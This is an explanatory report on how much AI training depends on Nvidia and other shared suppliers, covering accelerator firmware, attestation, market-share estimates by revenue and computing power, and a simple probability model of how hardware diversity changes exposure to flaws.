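# Accelerator monoculture: security and oversight when AI training depends on one chip vendor

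## Accelerators, firmware and the meaning of monoculture

Companies train and run AI systems on accelerators, chips that carry out many arithmetic operations in parallel. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are the best-known examples. Much of the world's AI computing runs on Nvidia's accelerators, and Nvidia also writes the low-level software that starts and controls them. Security engineers call systems like these a monoculture because they share a component and therefore its flaws. The term comes from agriculture, where one disease can ruin a region's harvest if every farmer has planted the same variety.

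Monoculture also makes it easier for a government or a customer to check where accelerators are and what they are running, because one vendor can add the necessary feature to nearly all of them. Both the danger and this advantage depend on which parts the world's clusters have in common, and accelerators always work alongside other components.

### What is in a training cluster

Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, for example, is a rack of equipment for training and running large models. According to Nvidia's *System Hardware & Components*, it holds 72 accelerators and 36 ordinary processors (CPUs) on 18 trays, and draws up to 142 kilowatts. A large cluster joins many such racks.

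The bottom layer is the chip, which Nvidia designs and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes. TSMC is the main supplier to AI hardware firms, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks written for governments. Nobody can alter the circuits after they leave the factory, so an engineer who finds a flaw can only work around it in software. Beside each chip sit stacks of fast memory, 288 gigabytes per accelerator in this rack, which hold the model's weights (the numbers it has learned) during the computation. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of this memory, and they also sell it to Nvidia's competitors. A component that several vendors use, such as this memory or TSMC's factories, is a shared layer, and a company that buys accelerators from two of those vendors still depends on it.

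Firmware is low-level software, usually signed digitally by the vendor, that runs on a chip or server board and starts and controls it. When a server powers on, firmware prepares the accelerator before any program can use it. Nvidia publishes little about how this works in its products. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the process for an earlier accelerator, the H100, from patents, the open parts of Nvidia's code, and messages between the driver and the chip. One small processor on the H100, the Foundation Security Processor, starts early and checks Nvidia's signature on further firmware. It then launches that firmware on the GPU System Processor, which initialises the accelerator and manages its resources. A separate Secure Processor appears to handle the chip's proof of identity, although a talk at Nvidia's developer conference gave that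 job to the Foundation Security Processor, and the details remain unclear.

The driver package includes firmware for the GPU System Processor, according to Nvidia's *GSP Firmware*, and one file can serve several generations of accelerator. Installing a new driver therefore also changes the firmware that runs on the chip.

Each server also contains a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer with its own memory and network connection. Technicians use it to switch machines on and off, read temperatures and update firmware remotely. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), Nvidia's account of its security features, warns that the effects can be catastrophic if the wrong person gets access to the controller. Nvidia's recent accelerators have a confidential computing mode, which isolates a customer's data from whoever operates the machine.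 In that mode, the controller can read little beyond the card's health.

Programs use the accelerator through the driver, the vendor's software on the host computer. CUDA, Nvidia's platform for writing accelerator programs, runs on top of the driver. Customers often pack their programs into containers, which include the libraries the programs need. A cloud company that rents one server to several customers adds a hypervisor, which divides the server into virtual machines and can assign a whole accelerator to one of them.

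During training, the accelerators also have to exchange results constantly. Nine trays of switches connect all 72 accelerators in the rack, and separate network cards carry traffic to other racks. The switches and cards run their own firmware.

The suppliers vary from layer to layer, and so do the people who can change a layer once it is in the data centre:

| Layer | Who supplies it | Who can change it after delivery |
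|---|---|---|
| Accelerator chip | Nvidia designs, TSMC manufactures | Nobody |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nobody |
| On-chip firmware | Nvidia | Nvidia writes and signs updates; the operator installs them |
| Management controller | Nvidia or the server maker | The supplier writes updates; the operator installs them |
| Driver and CUDA | Nvidia | Nvidia writes updates; the operator or the cloud customer installs them |
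| Hypervisor | The cloud company, often from open-source code | The cloud company |
| Containers | The customer, Nvidia, open-source projects | The customer |
| Network between accelerators | Nvidia in this rack, other vendors in some clusters | The supplier writes updates; the operator installs them |

The GB300 rack depends on far fewer suppliers than that suggests. Its December release notes (Nvidia, 2025) cover the accelerator firmware, the management controllers, the network cards, the switches and the driver in one package. The same firmware version for one security chip appears in four bundles, two for the compute trays and two for the switch trays. Fixing an occasional drop in communication speed required changes to the driver, the network management software and the accelerator firmware together. So a diagram may show layers as separate even though one company's engineers change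 several of them at once.

Buying from a different brand does not help much either. Lenovo Press publishes a product guide to the same 72-accelerator rack, and Supermicro's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture Solutions* (2025) advertises it. Smaller systems can mix vendors more. Nvidia lists Intel processors as the host for the DGX B300, a server with eight accelerators.

### How a chip proves what it is

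Someone who rents an accelerator, or who wants to inspect one in another country, cannot look inside it. The usual solution starts from a root of trust, the hardware and keys that every later security check on a chip relies on. Nvidia, for example, burns a unique, permanent identity key into each accelerator during manufacture. The root of trust also supports secure boot, in which the accelerator runs only firmware that carries Nvidia's signature.

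Attestation is a signed statement that a remote party can check, in which a chip reports its identity and the software it runs. A hospital could demand such a statement from a rented accelerator before sending it patient records. In the arrangement that *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes, the hospital would check two statements, one from an Intel processor about the virtual machine and one from the Nvidia accelerator. The accelerator releases the session keys only after the chain of signatures proves valid.

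The hospital can now worry less about the cloud company, but it has to trust two chip makers. Attestation only identifies the firmware, so an accelerator with genuine but flawed firmware will pass, at least until the vendor publishes the flaw and the checker starts rejecting the old version.

A side channel is information that a system leaks through its physical or timing behaviour instead of its intended outputs. The time a computation takes, for instance, may reveal something about the data in it. Accelerators contain performance counters that help programmers find slow code, and an observer could use them to infer what the chip is doing, so Nvidia disables them in the full confidential mode. (Nertney and Mandakolathur put the management controller under the heading of side channels too. That is a looser use of the term, since the controller is a back entrance and not a leak.)

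Proposals for governing AI through its hardware use the same technology. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature of a chip, its firmware or its software that helps to verify or enforce rules about the chip's location or use. For example, an accelerator could send a signed reply that helps an export authority confirm which country the chip is in, but the authority can trust that reply only as far as it can trust the keys and firmware behind it.

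### Three kinds of failure

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to insure AI agents, distinguishes between "single point of failure", "correlated failure" and "systemic risk". People who worry about monocultures tend to use these terms almost interchangeably, but insurers need to distinguish them because they have to work out how many claims one event could produce.

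A single point of failure is a component whose failure stops or compromises the whole system. Trout and colleagues give the example of a large cloud company whose outage takes its customers' AI agents offline. Failures are correlated when they occur together more often than independent failures would, typically because one cause affects many separate systems, such as a court ruling that makes many AI developers liable on the same day. In a systemic failure, one failure causes others through the way the parties interact, as in a bank run, where each withdrawal gives the next depositor a reason to withdraw.

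The categories overlap. In the glossary to the same study, a single point of failure produces correlated losses among the policyholders who depend on it. "Single point of failure" describes how a system is built, while "correlated failure" describes what happens to a group of systems. Three cases involving accelerators illustrate the distinction.

Suppose first that a thief steals the key a vendor uses to sign its firmware. This is a supply-chain compromise, meaning tampering with a supplier, or theft from one, that puts its customers at risk. Every cluster keeps running, but on any chip that trusts the key, a valid signature no longer proves that firmware came from the vendor, and customers cannot fix this themselves. The key was a single point of failure for the signature check. Customers would suffer correlated failures only if someone later used the key against many of them.

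A driver flaw at ten companies is different because no central component has failed. Each company has its own copy of the flaw, and one that installs the corrected driver is safe from it whatever the other nine do. If a common trigger reaches several companies before they update, the result is a correlated failure, even if the problem does not spread from one company to another.

A chip shortage is harder to classify. If it starts because one factory stops and no other can make the part, that factory is a single point of failure for new supply, although accelerators already in service keep working. The shortage is also correlated, because it affects many buyers at once. It becomes systemic when buyers' reactions make it worse for each other. For example, one company orders twice what it needs out of fear, the queue lengthens, and others start to hoard. Better security would not prevent such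 a shortage, because it doesn't result from a flaw in any chip.

The classification matters because the remedies differ. Buying from a second vendor might protect some of the ten companies from a driver flaw, but it would do little about a problem at the factory if both vendors use the same one. The remedy for a stolen key is to protect the key better and have a way to replace it.

### Research on shared models and shared chips

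The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* found little research on predicting or mitigating single points of failure in AI, and no established method for modelling their effects. It mostly discusses models, such as how a security flaw in a dominant model might expose banks and government agencies at the same time. It mentions growing dependence on a few companies for GPUs and cloud services, but mainly as a matter of market power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also focuses on models, and adds that separately developed ones may share weaknesses because they process information in similar ways. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), which deals with British financial regulation, compares firms' common reliance on a few models to a monoculture and says that the infrastructure the model suppliers depend on is even more concentrated.

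Trout and colleagues go further than most by listing six sources of accumulated risk. The list includes cloud companies, model providers and software tools, but not accelerator vendors.

The findings about models do not apply directly to chips. Trout and colleagues find some reassurance in the fact that most application developers keep a second model provider as a backup, and that AI companies rebuild much of their technology every few months, which keeps old flaws from lingering. Both points apply less to hardware. Two rival model providers may run on the same accelerators, in which case the backup shares the hardware flaw. Nvidia can replace a driver quickly, but the circuits and identity keys stay the same for the life of the chip. The failures also differ, because a bad model gives all its users poor answers, which some of them may notice, while a bad accelerator might do all its arithmetic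 correctly and still leak the weights.

### Three kinds of harm

The theft of models or data is the most familiar of these harms. A model's weights may have cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars to produce, and they have to be stored unencrypted in the accelerator's memory while it computes with them.

Another harm is corrupted or stopped training. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) lists corrupted models and hidden backdoors among the possible results of malicious circuits in an accelerator. Corruption might go unnoticed until somebody uses the model, unlike a stopped training run, which is expensive but obvious.

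Nvidia's confidential computing mode aims to keep data secret and unaltered, but it does not prevent someone from halting the computation. Nertney and Mandakolathur place denial-of-service attacks outside its scope, and whoever controls the host can cut the power.

The remaining harm is the loss of the ability to verify what chips are doing. It falls outside the usual security categories of confidentiality, integrity and availability, though it often begins with a breach of integrity in firmware or keys. It deserves separate treatment because it harms different people. A company whose weights leak or whose training run stops has good reason to find and fix the fault. Unreliable attestation harms outsiders who depend on it, such as cloud customers, export authorities or other parties to an agreement on AI. The owner of the accelerators may lose nothing, and would benefit if it had something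 to hide.

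## Market and training records: how much runs on one vendor

A single flaw could reach further if more accelerators share it. Published estimates of Nvidia's share range from about 60% to about 90%, mostly because they measure different things. Estimates based on revenue are the highest, and those based on computing power are lower. The hardware used in frontier training runs is the hardest to measure because developers rarely disclose it.

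### Revenue

Nvidia's data centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier. AMD, its main rival in GPUs, brought in $8.5 billion from data centres in the third quarter (Kovar, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*, 2026). Broadcom, which helps Google and others build their own accelerators, sold $16.7 billion of AI chips in the quarter that ended on 2 August (Xinhua, *Broadcom Q3 revenue jumps 86 pct on strong AI demand*, 2026). Nvidia accounts for about 81% of the three companies' combined total.

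This figure is rough because AMD's revenue includes ordinary server processors and Broadcom's includes networking products. Nvidia's current platform also combines GPUs with processors and network cards, as the market research firm Dell'Oro Group points out. Broadcom's quarter ended almost three months before Nvidia's, which matters because Broadcom's AI sales had just grown 54% in one quarter. The total also leaves out Huawei's Ascend chips and most of the value of Trainium, the accelerator that Amazon designs for its own data centres. The Chinese business site Huxiu, in *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), puts Nvidia at about 90% of the accelerator market but gives no method for the estimate.

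Revenue figures also overstate Nvidia's share of the world's hardware because Nvidia charges high prices, with a gross margin of about 75%. Google pays Broadcom a supplier's price for TPUs, so the same amount of computing generates less revenue. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that an hour on Google's TPUv7 costs 44% less than an hour on Nvidia's GB200, a chip with a similar rated speed.

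Market share would also look different if measured in chips rather than revenue. insideHPC's *Study* (2025) reports a Dell'Oro forecast that companies' custom accelerators will make up half of all shipments by 2029, while GPUs sold on the open market will still bring in most of the revenue.

### Installed computing power

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI development, avoids the price problem by measuring speed. It divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. A TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts a million of them as 2.3 million "H100-equivalents". Amazon's Trainium2 counts as about two-thirds of an H100.

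By the end of 2025 Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Google held about 5 million H100-equivalents from all vendors, roughly a quarter of the world's total according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). These figures imply a world total of about 20 million and an Nvidia share of about 65%. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) gives a more recent share of about three-fifths.

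Epoch AI works out Nvidia's and AMD's chip numbers from the companies' reported revenue, so these estimates are not independent of the revenue figures. Most of its ranges span a factor of about two, and it has the least confidence in its Trainium numbers. It also uses speeds from specification sheets, which real programs may not reach.

Epoch AI counts chips on delivery, and installation can take months, so some of the chips it counts aren't running yet. In early 2025, many customers had Nvidia's GB200 racks but reportedly couldn't use them for months because of overheating. This was a correlated failure with no attacker involved. Broadcom's chief executive told analysts that the company could ship significantly more chips, but he wondered whether customers would deploy them on time (Millward, *Broadcom Q3 Results*, 2026).

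Measuring accelerators by speed can also understate the security risk from old ones. A new accelerator may count as several old ones, but a driver flaw that affects them all puts each machine at risk. Old accelerators could therefore make up a large part of what an attacker can reach, even though they add little to the world's computing power.

### What the leading developers train on

Revenue and installed power don't show what frontier developers use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that most of the world's AI computing power probably goes to other work. Cloud companies rent accelerators to thousands of customers, and Meta uses many of its own to recommend posts and advertisements.

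Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five American developers used in December 2025. The table combines those estimates with information about the developers' hardware from the explorer's documentation. The ranges are 90% confidence intervals.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | Predominantly Nvidia |
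| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | Mainly Google TPU |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | Amazon Trainium, Google TPU, Nvidia |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | Nvidia, some AMD |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) | Nvidia |

OpenAI rents nearly all its accelerators, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the GPU rental company CoreWeave. It has signed deals for AMD GPUs and Trainium, and it is developing a chip with Broadcom that Huxiu calls "Jalapeno". Epoch AI assumes that none of these mattered much in 2025. How far they have replaced Nvidia since then is not public. Nvidia told investors that one "AI research and deployment company" accounted for a meaningful part of its revenue through cloud services. Epoch AI concludes that this was very likely OpenAI, which describes itself in those words.

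Anthropic has the most varied hardware of the five. Epoch AI estimates that Trainium2 chips drew about half of the electricity used by its computing equipment at the end of 2025. The estimate of Anthropic's total power comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for investors, so it deserves some caution. One Amazon site in Indiana had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, and Anthropic was probably the only or main user. In 2026 Anthropic expanded on more than one platform. The Indiana site grew by about 200,000 H100-equivalents in the first half of the year, and in May the company agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. These figures don't show which chips Anthropic used to train each model.

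Google's position is nearly the reverse of OpenAI's. TPUs supply about three-quarters of its computing power, and Nvidia chips supply most of the rest. Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, relies primarily on TPUs. Some of Google's Nvidia chips serve cloud customers who want GPUs, but the split between those customers and DeepMind isn't public. Google also agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX from October 2026, so it may be using more Nvidia hardware than before. Huxiu reports that Google and Amazon still spend most of their capital budgets on Nvidia products. For Google, this is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimates, which, unlike Huxiu's claim, are published with their calculations.

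Meta has disclosed more about individual training runs. It trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, and Llama 4 Behemoth, which it never released, on 32,000. About a fifth of Meta's computing power at the end of 2025 came from AMD, but it is unclear how much of that was used to train frontier models. Epoch AI's figures leave out the accelerators Meta designs itself, whose volume was relatively low in 2025.

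SpaceXAI is the simplest case. It trained Grok 2 on 20,000 H100s rented from Oracle, and has since relied mainly on two SpaceX sites near Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. At the end of 2025, Colossus 1 had about 230,000 Nvidia GPUs and Colossus 2 had at least 110,000. These are among Epoch AI's most certain figures because SpaceX has published many of them.

Chinese developers are much harder to assess, and Epoch AI's data on users excludes them. DeepSeek stated in its technical report that it trained V3, a model from December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. That evidence is old for this field, and the supply of chips has changed since.

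Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and Huawei had by then overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of their computing power, at least by rated speed. In April 2026 Nvidia was preparing to export its H200 to China. By November, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), the company's forecast for the next quarter assumed no revenue from data centre accelerators there. But Chinese laboratories may also use smuggled Nvidia chips or rent Nvidia chips abroad, and Epoch AI's figures for China exclude both. So Huawei's lead doesn't establish that most Chinese training has moved to its Ascend chips.

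### Does most frontier training run on Nvidia?

The five American developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, of which Nvidia probably supplied between half and two-thirds. The lower figure assumes that DeepMind and Anthropic used no Nvidia chips, which is certainly wrong for Anthropic. The higher figure assumes that DeepMind used the same mix of chips as Google as a whole, and that all of Anthropic's chips except Trainium were Nvidia's. Both assume that Meta's laboratory used the same mix as the rest of Meta. Either figure could also be off because the ranges in the table are wide.

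These developers probably do run mostly on Nvidia chips, but by a much smaller margin than Nvidia's revenue suggests. Two of the four largest users, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, do much of their work on other chips. On these numbers, it would be wrong to claim that a flaw in Nvidia's products would expose nearly all frontier AI.

The same data doesn't show what share of *training* runs on Nvidia, because it also covers serving users and running research experiments. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly between research and development and serving users. Most of the 2024 research and development total went to experiments rather than final training runs. A company could train its models on one kind of accelerator and serve them on another without changing any number in the table.

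All the individual runs mentioned above used Nvidia hardware, but they are a poor sample of the industry. They come from Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, and the first two depend heavily on Nvidia. They are not evidence of how Google or Anthropic trains its models.

### Monoculture in one company and across the field

If DeepMind trained only on TPUs, it would add to the field's hardware diversity but would itself depend on one type of chip. A flaw in Nvidia's driver would not affect its training, but a serious flaw in the TPU's firmware could affect everything it was training. The field would still have its Nvidia clusters, which would reassure the public somewhat but do little to help Google.

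SpaceXAI depends on one chip vendor and adds to the industry's dependence on that vendor. Anthropic could in principle move work from one kind of accelerator to another. That would help it keep training if one platform failed, although moving a large training run between chips takes engineering work. It might not help protect the model's weights, because a thief needs only one copy, and a company that stores its weights on three kinds of system has to secure all three.

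Alternatives to Nvidia's chips are also becoming shared platforms. Google long kept its TPUs in its own data centres, but it now sells them to other companies, and Anthropic already trains and runs models on them. Wider use of TPUs makes Nvidia less dominant, but developers that use the same chip are still exposed to the same flaws. A flaw in TPUs, for example, could affect both Google and Anthropic, two of the world's leading developers.

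Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The 71% is slightly more than Nvidia's share of the chips. These companies also choose the hypervisors, install the updates and control the management networks, so one operator's mistake could affect several developers, regardless of which accelerators those developers rent.

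Rival AI developers can depend on the same data-centre operator. SpaceXAI trains in SpaceX's data centres, Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX, and Google and the start-up Reflection AI have also signed deals for capacity. CoreWeave has sold capacity to Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic.

### Layers that rival vendors share

Some shared layers could carry a security flaw from one vendor's systems to another's, while others mainly create a risk of shortages.

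TSMC manufactures chips for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. It also does much of the advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory. Huawei is the main exception, because US export controls cut it off from TSMC. An earthquake in Taiwan or a blockade of the island could stop new supply to nearly all the other vendors at once, and they already compete for TSMC's capacity. Huxiu describes reserved capacity at TSMC as one of Nvidia's chief advantages. Nvidia's commitments to buy from its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in its latest quarter.

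A security flaw is less likely to spread through TSMC. It makes each customer's chip from a separate design, so a design error in one doesn't pass to the others. Someone inside the factory might tamper with a chip, but would have to do so separately for each design. TSMC is therefore mainly a supply risk, though a very large one.

High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside each chip, is also mainly a supply risk, since nearly all of it comes from three companies. It could spread a flaw more easily than the factory could, because a physical weakness in one maker's memory could affect every accelerator that contains it. The severity would depend partly on how each vendor detects and corrects memory errors.

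Broadcom is another shared supplier, though it gets less attention. Google's TPUs and OpenAI's planned chip both depend on its engineering, and Huxiu lists Meta and Amazon among the companies working with it on alternatives to Nvidia. Switching from Nvidia to a custom accelerator may therefore replace one shared supplier with another. If Broadcom reuses the same circuits or firmware in several customers' chips, an error could appear in all of them. The sales records don't cover this reuse. Broadcom also sells the networking equipment that connects accelerators, which has its own firmware.

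The firmware on management controllers is a clearer security risk. Many server makers license it from the same specialist companies, such as AMI, or build it from the open-source project OpenBMC. Servers with different brands and accelerators can therefore run closely related code on a component that can switch the machine off or replace its firmware. Researchers have found serious flaws in such code. Shortages are hardly an issue, because software is easy to copy.

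Developers also write most of their training programs in a few frameworks. PyTorch, which began at Meta, runs on Nvidia and AMD GPUs and supports TPUs and Trainium. JAX, from Google, runs on TPUs and GPUs. A malicious or flawed release could affect training on any of these chips, since the framework handles the model and its data directly. A framework is easier to fix than firmware, though, and a company can keep using an old version until it has checked the new one.

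Huawei's customers in China avoid more of these dependencies than anyone else, mostly because of export controls. They still use open-source software from abroad, and they have fewer alternative suppliers if Huawei's chips have a flaw.

### Firmware versions and isolation

Nvidia's market share sets only an upper limit on how much computing power a flaw in its products could affect. If about 65% of the world's computing power runs on its chips, a flaw in one driver can affect at most that share, and perhaps far less. Estimating the risk also requires knowing how many of those systems have the same flaw at the same time.

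Even a fleet from a single vendor can be varied. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had about three chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation for every two from the newer Blackwell generation. A hardware flaw in one generation might be absent from the other, but one firmware file can serve several generations, so a software flaw might affect both. Epoch AI infers this mix from Nvidia's sales and OpenAI's electricity use, which don't reveal which driver or firmware versions the machines run.

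Isolation is just as hard to judge from outside. An accelerator that several cloud customers use is exposed to more people than one in a closed cluster, though both count equally towards Nvidia's share. Anthropic rents a whole data centre at Colossus 1, which might make it easier to keep outsiders out. But the number of GPUs it rents there and the price it pays don't show who administers the management controllers or whether their network connects to SpaceX's other sites.

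Operators could answer these questions from their own inventories. The answers would also be useful to attackers, so operators have a good reason not to publish them.

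## Theory: what monoculture changes about risk

If half of Nvidia's customers switched to other chips, a flaw in its driver would expose fewer machines, but flaws in its competitors' drivers would expose more, so the world might not be safer overall. Computer scientists have argued about this tradeoff since the 1990s, mostly in relation to Microsoft Windows, and much of their disagreement arises because they are considering different harms.

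### From biology to Windows

In *Building Diverse Computer Systems*, Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997) argued from biology. An ecosystem dominated by a few species is more vulnerable to fire and disease, and a species with little genetic variety is less healthy. Differences between individuals' immune systems help control epidemics. Computer makers, by contrast, try to make every copy of a system identical. This makes programs easier to write and repair, but an intruder who finds a way into one computer can enter every computer with the same configuration.

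Forrest and colleagues reasoned that if intruders had to tailor each attack to one machine, only sites with high-value information would be worth attacking, and those sites could pay for stronger protection. A frontier AI developer is one of those sites, so this argument offers it little reassurance.

In *CyberInsecurity*, seven security specialists turned the analogy into a case against Microsoft (Geer, Pfleeger et al., 2003). They began with the premise that power grids, food distribution and air traffic control can't work without networked computers. They also argued that attackers grow stronger as the network grows, because attackers hijack other people's machines. They estimated that the internet's computing power was doubling every ten months, and that the power available to attackers was doubling at the same rate if the fraction of machines open to misuse stayed constant.

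They then argued that an attack threatens a whole society only if it hits something unique and indispensable, such as the computer that handles emergency calls, or if it spreads uncontrollably from machine to machine. A government can concentrate its defences around the unique targets, but not around millions of home and office computers whose users know little about security. The Nimda and Slammer worms spread quickly among such machines because nearly all of them had the same vulnerabilities.

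The next premise, which matters most for accelerators, is that backup machines protect against random faults but not against an attack that can reach both a machine and its backup. Random faults rarely stop two computers on the same day. Geer and colleagues concluded that a society needs different kinds of computer to protect against such an attack.

The rest of the argument was about Microsoft. Windows had about 94% of the American market for consumer client software, and Microsoft tied its programs so closely to the operating system that customers couldn't easily leave. Those ties also made the software complex, and complexity leads to flaws. Since customers couldn't easily leave, the market wouldn't correct the problem, and governments had to. The step about complexity is the weakest. The paper assumed that complexity grows with the square of the amount of code and inferred, without counting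 flaws, that Windows should have 15 to 35 times as many as its rivals.

The argument about worms and untrained users fits AI training poorly, because a training cluster has professional staff and is more like the emergency-call computer than a home PC. The point about backups still applies, since a second Nvidia cluster is useful when the first one loses power but not when both have the same driver flaw.

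Geer and colleagues opposed splitting Microsoft into an operating system company and an applications company, because that would produce two monopolies. They wanted Microsoft to publish its interfaces and offer Office on rival systems, and they wanted a rule that no operating system could exceed 50% of the installed base in a critical industry or in government. Their warning about Microsoft's planned "trusted computing", which would have brought attestation to ordinary PCs, also bears on hardware-based governance. They feared that it would lock customers in more tightly than ever, in the name of protecting them.

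The paper is famous partly because its lead author, Geer, lost his job at @stake, a security company that had Microsoft as a major client. LWN's *Monopolies and security* (2003) carried readers' comments about his departure two days after the paper was published. Microsoft denied putting pressure on @stake, according to AP's *Expert* (2004). The paper's publisher also had an interest, as a trade association that had backed the antitrust case against Microsoft. In October 2003, members of Congress questioned the Department of Homeland Security about monoculture, and its chief information officer said it would probably use more Linux and Unix. eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) found that the department still relied mainly on Windows, which had 97% of the desktop market.

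### A model of exposure

Basic probability theory shows the effects and limits of a change in market shares. Suppose several platforms divide the world's AI computing, and platform *i* has a share *s*ᵢ. Each platform has an exploitable flaw with probability *q*, independently of the others, and a flaw exposes every machine on its platform.

Platform *i* therefore adds *s*ᵢ to the exposed share with probability *q* and nothing otherwise, for an average of *q* × *s*ᵢ. The shares sum to one, so the expected exposed share is *q* however the market is divided, and replacing Nvidia's chips with another vendor's doesn't change it.

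It does change the spread around the average. Each platform contributes *q*(1 − *q*) × *s*ᵢ² to the variance, and the variances of independent events add up:

variance of the exposed share = *q*(1 − *q*) × (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²)

Economists use the same sum of squared shares, the Herfindahl index, to measure how concentrated a market is. It equals 1 for a monopoly and 0.25 for four companies with equal shares.

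For real accelerators, the estimates of installed computing power at the end of 2025 imply shares of about 65% for Nvidia and 19% for Google's TPUs. If Amazon, AMD and Huawei split the rest evenly, the index is about 0.47, close to the 0.5 that two equal platforms would produce. The true split is different, but this hardly changes the index, because Nvidia's share alone contributes nine-tenths of it. Using revenue instead, with Nvidia at 81% of the three-company total, raises the index to about 0.68.

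The table compares four markets with *q* = 0.1, a number chosen for easy arithmetic and not an estimate.

| | One platform | Two equal | Four equal | Approximate real shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected exposed share | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Standard deviation, in percentage points | 30 | 21 | 15 | 20 |
| Chance that everything is exposed | 10% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| Chance that more than half is exposed | 10% | 1% | 0.37% | 10% |
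| Chance that at least one platform is exposed | 10% | 19% | 34% | 41% |

In the last column, the chance that more than half of all AI computing is exposed is 10% for the real market, the same as for a complete monoculture, because Nvidia alone has more than half and the other four platforms together have less. A flaw in all five platforms at once is extremely unlikely, but small competitors can't reduce the 10% chance until the largest platform falls below 50%.

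This gives some support to the 50% cap that Geer and colleagues proposed, but they went too far in saying it would make monoculture risk moot. With two equal platforms, there is still a 19% chance that at least half of all computing is exposed.

### Harms that need one failure and harms that need all

Suppose a company spreads its work over four platforms and can keep training as long as one of them has no flaw. With *q* = 0.1, the chance that all four have a flaw, leaving the company nowhere safe to train, is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%. That is a thousand times lower than the 10% chance with a single platform.

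Now suppose the same company keeps a complete copy of its best model on each platform, so that a thief has four places to try. The chance that all four platforms are sound is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, which leaves a 34% chance that at least one is open. With a single platform it was 10%, so diversity has more than tripled the risk. (An open platform isn't a stolen model, as someone still has to find the flaw and get to the machine.)

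Anthropic uses three kinds of accelerator, so both effects apply to it. In this risk model, it has a 0.1% chance of losing all three and a 27% chance that at least one is open. It could keep some of the benefit without all of the added risk by storing its most valuable weights on only one platform and using the others for less sensitive work, but it would then have no fallback platform for the AI model that uses those weights.

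Losing the ability to verify what chips are doing is usually like model theft, in that one bad platform is enough to cause the harm. A company with something to hide will prefer the platform whose attestation is unreliable. With each additional vendor, the authority has another set of keys and firmware to worry about.

In this model, a company that switches from Nvidia to a less popular chip still has a 10% chance of exposure, but the switch makes an industry-wide failure less likely. The company pays for the switch, and others get most of the benefit. That is a reason to expect the market to produce too little diversity, even without the lock-in that Geer and colleagues complained about.

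### A flaw in a shared layer

Rival accelerators can depend on the same management-controller firmware or training framework. Suppose, again only for illustration, that such a shared layer has a 2% chance of a flaw that exposes every platform, and that each platform still has its own independent 10% chance of a flaw.

With one platform, the chance that everything is exposed is now 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1, or 11.8%. With four equal platforms, it is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0001, or about 2.01%, which is about 200 times the 0.01% chance without the shared layer. Adding more platforms can't bring the figure below 2%, the chance of a flaw in the shared layer.

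Nearly all the remaining risk of a total failure comes from the shared layer, so additional spending should go there. Halving the chance of the common flaw would halve the risk, while adding a fifth vendor would reduce it by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. If a few independent platforms already exist, a government worried about total failure could therefore get more for its money by auditing common controller firmware than by subsidising another chip company.

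### Where the assumptions are doubtful

The model assumes that all platforms are equally likely to have a flaw. Nvidia's may be less likely to have one, because its security team may be larger than its competitors' and more outside researchers may examine its products. Suppose its chance of a serious flaw is 5% and each rival's is 15%. If everyone used Nvidia, the expected exposed share would be 5%. If Nvidia and three rivals had equal market shares, it would be 12.5%. Diversity would still cut the chance of total exposure from 5% to about 0.02%, but smaller failures would be more frequent. If Nvidia's products were more likely than its rivals' to have a serious flaw, moving away from them would reduce both the expected exposed share and the chance of total exposure.

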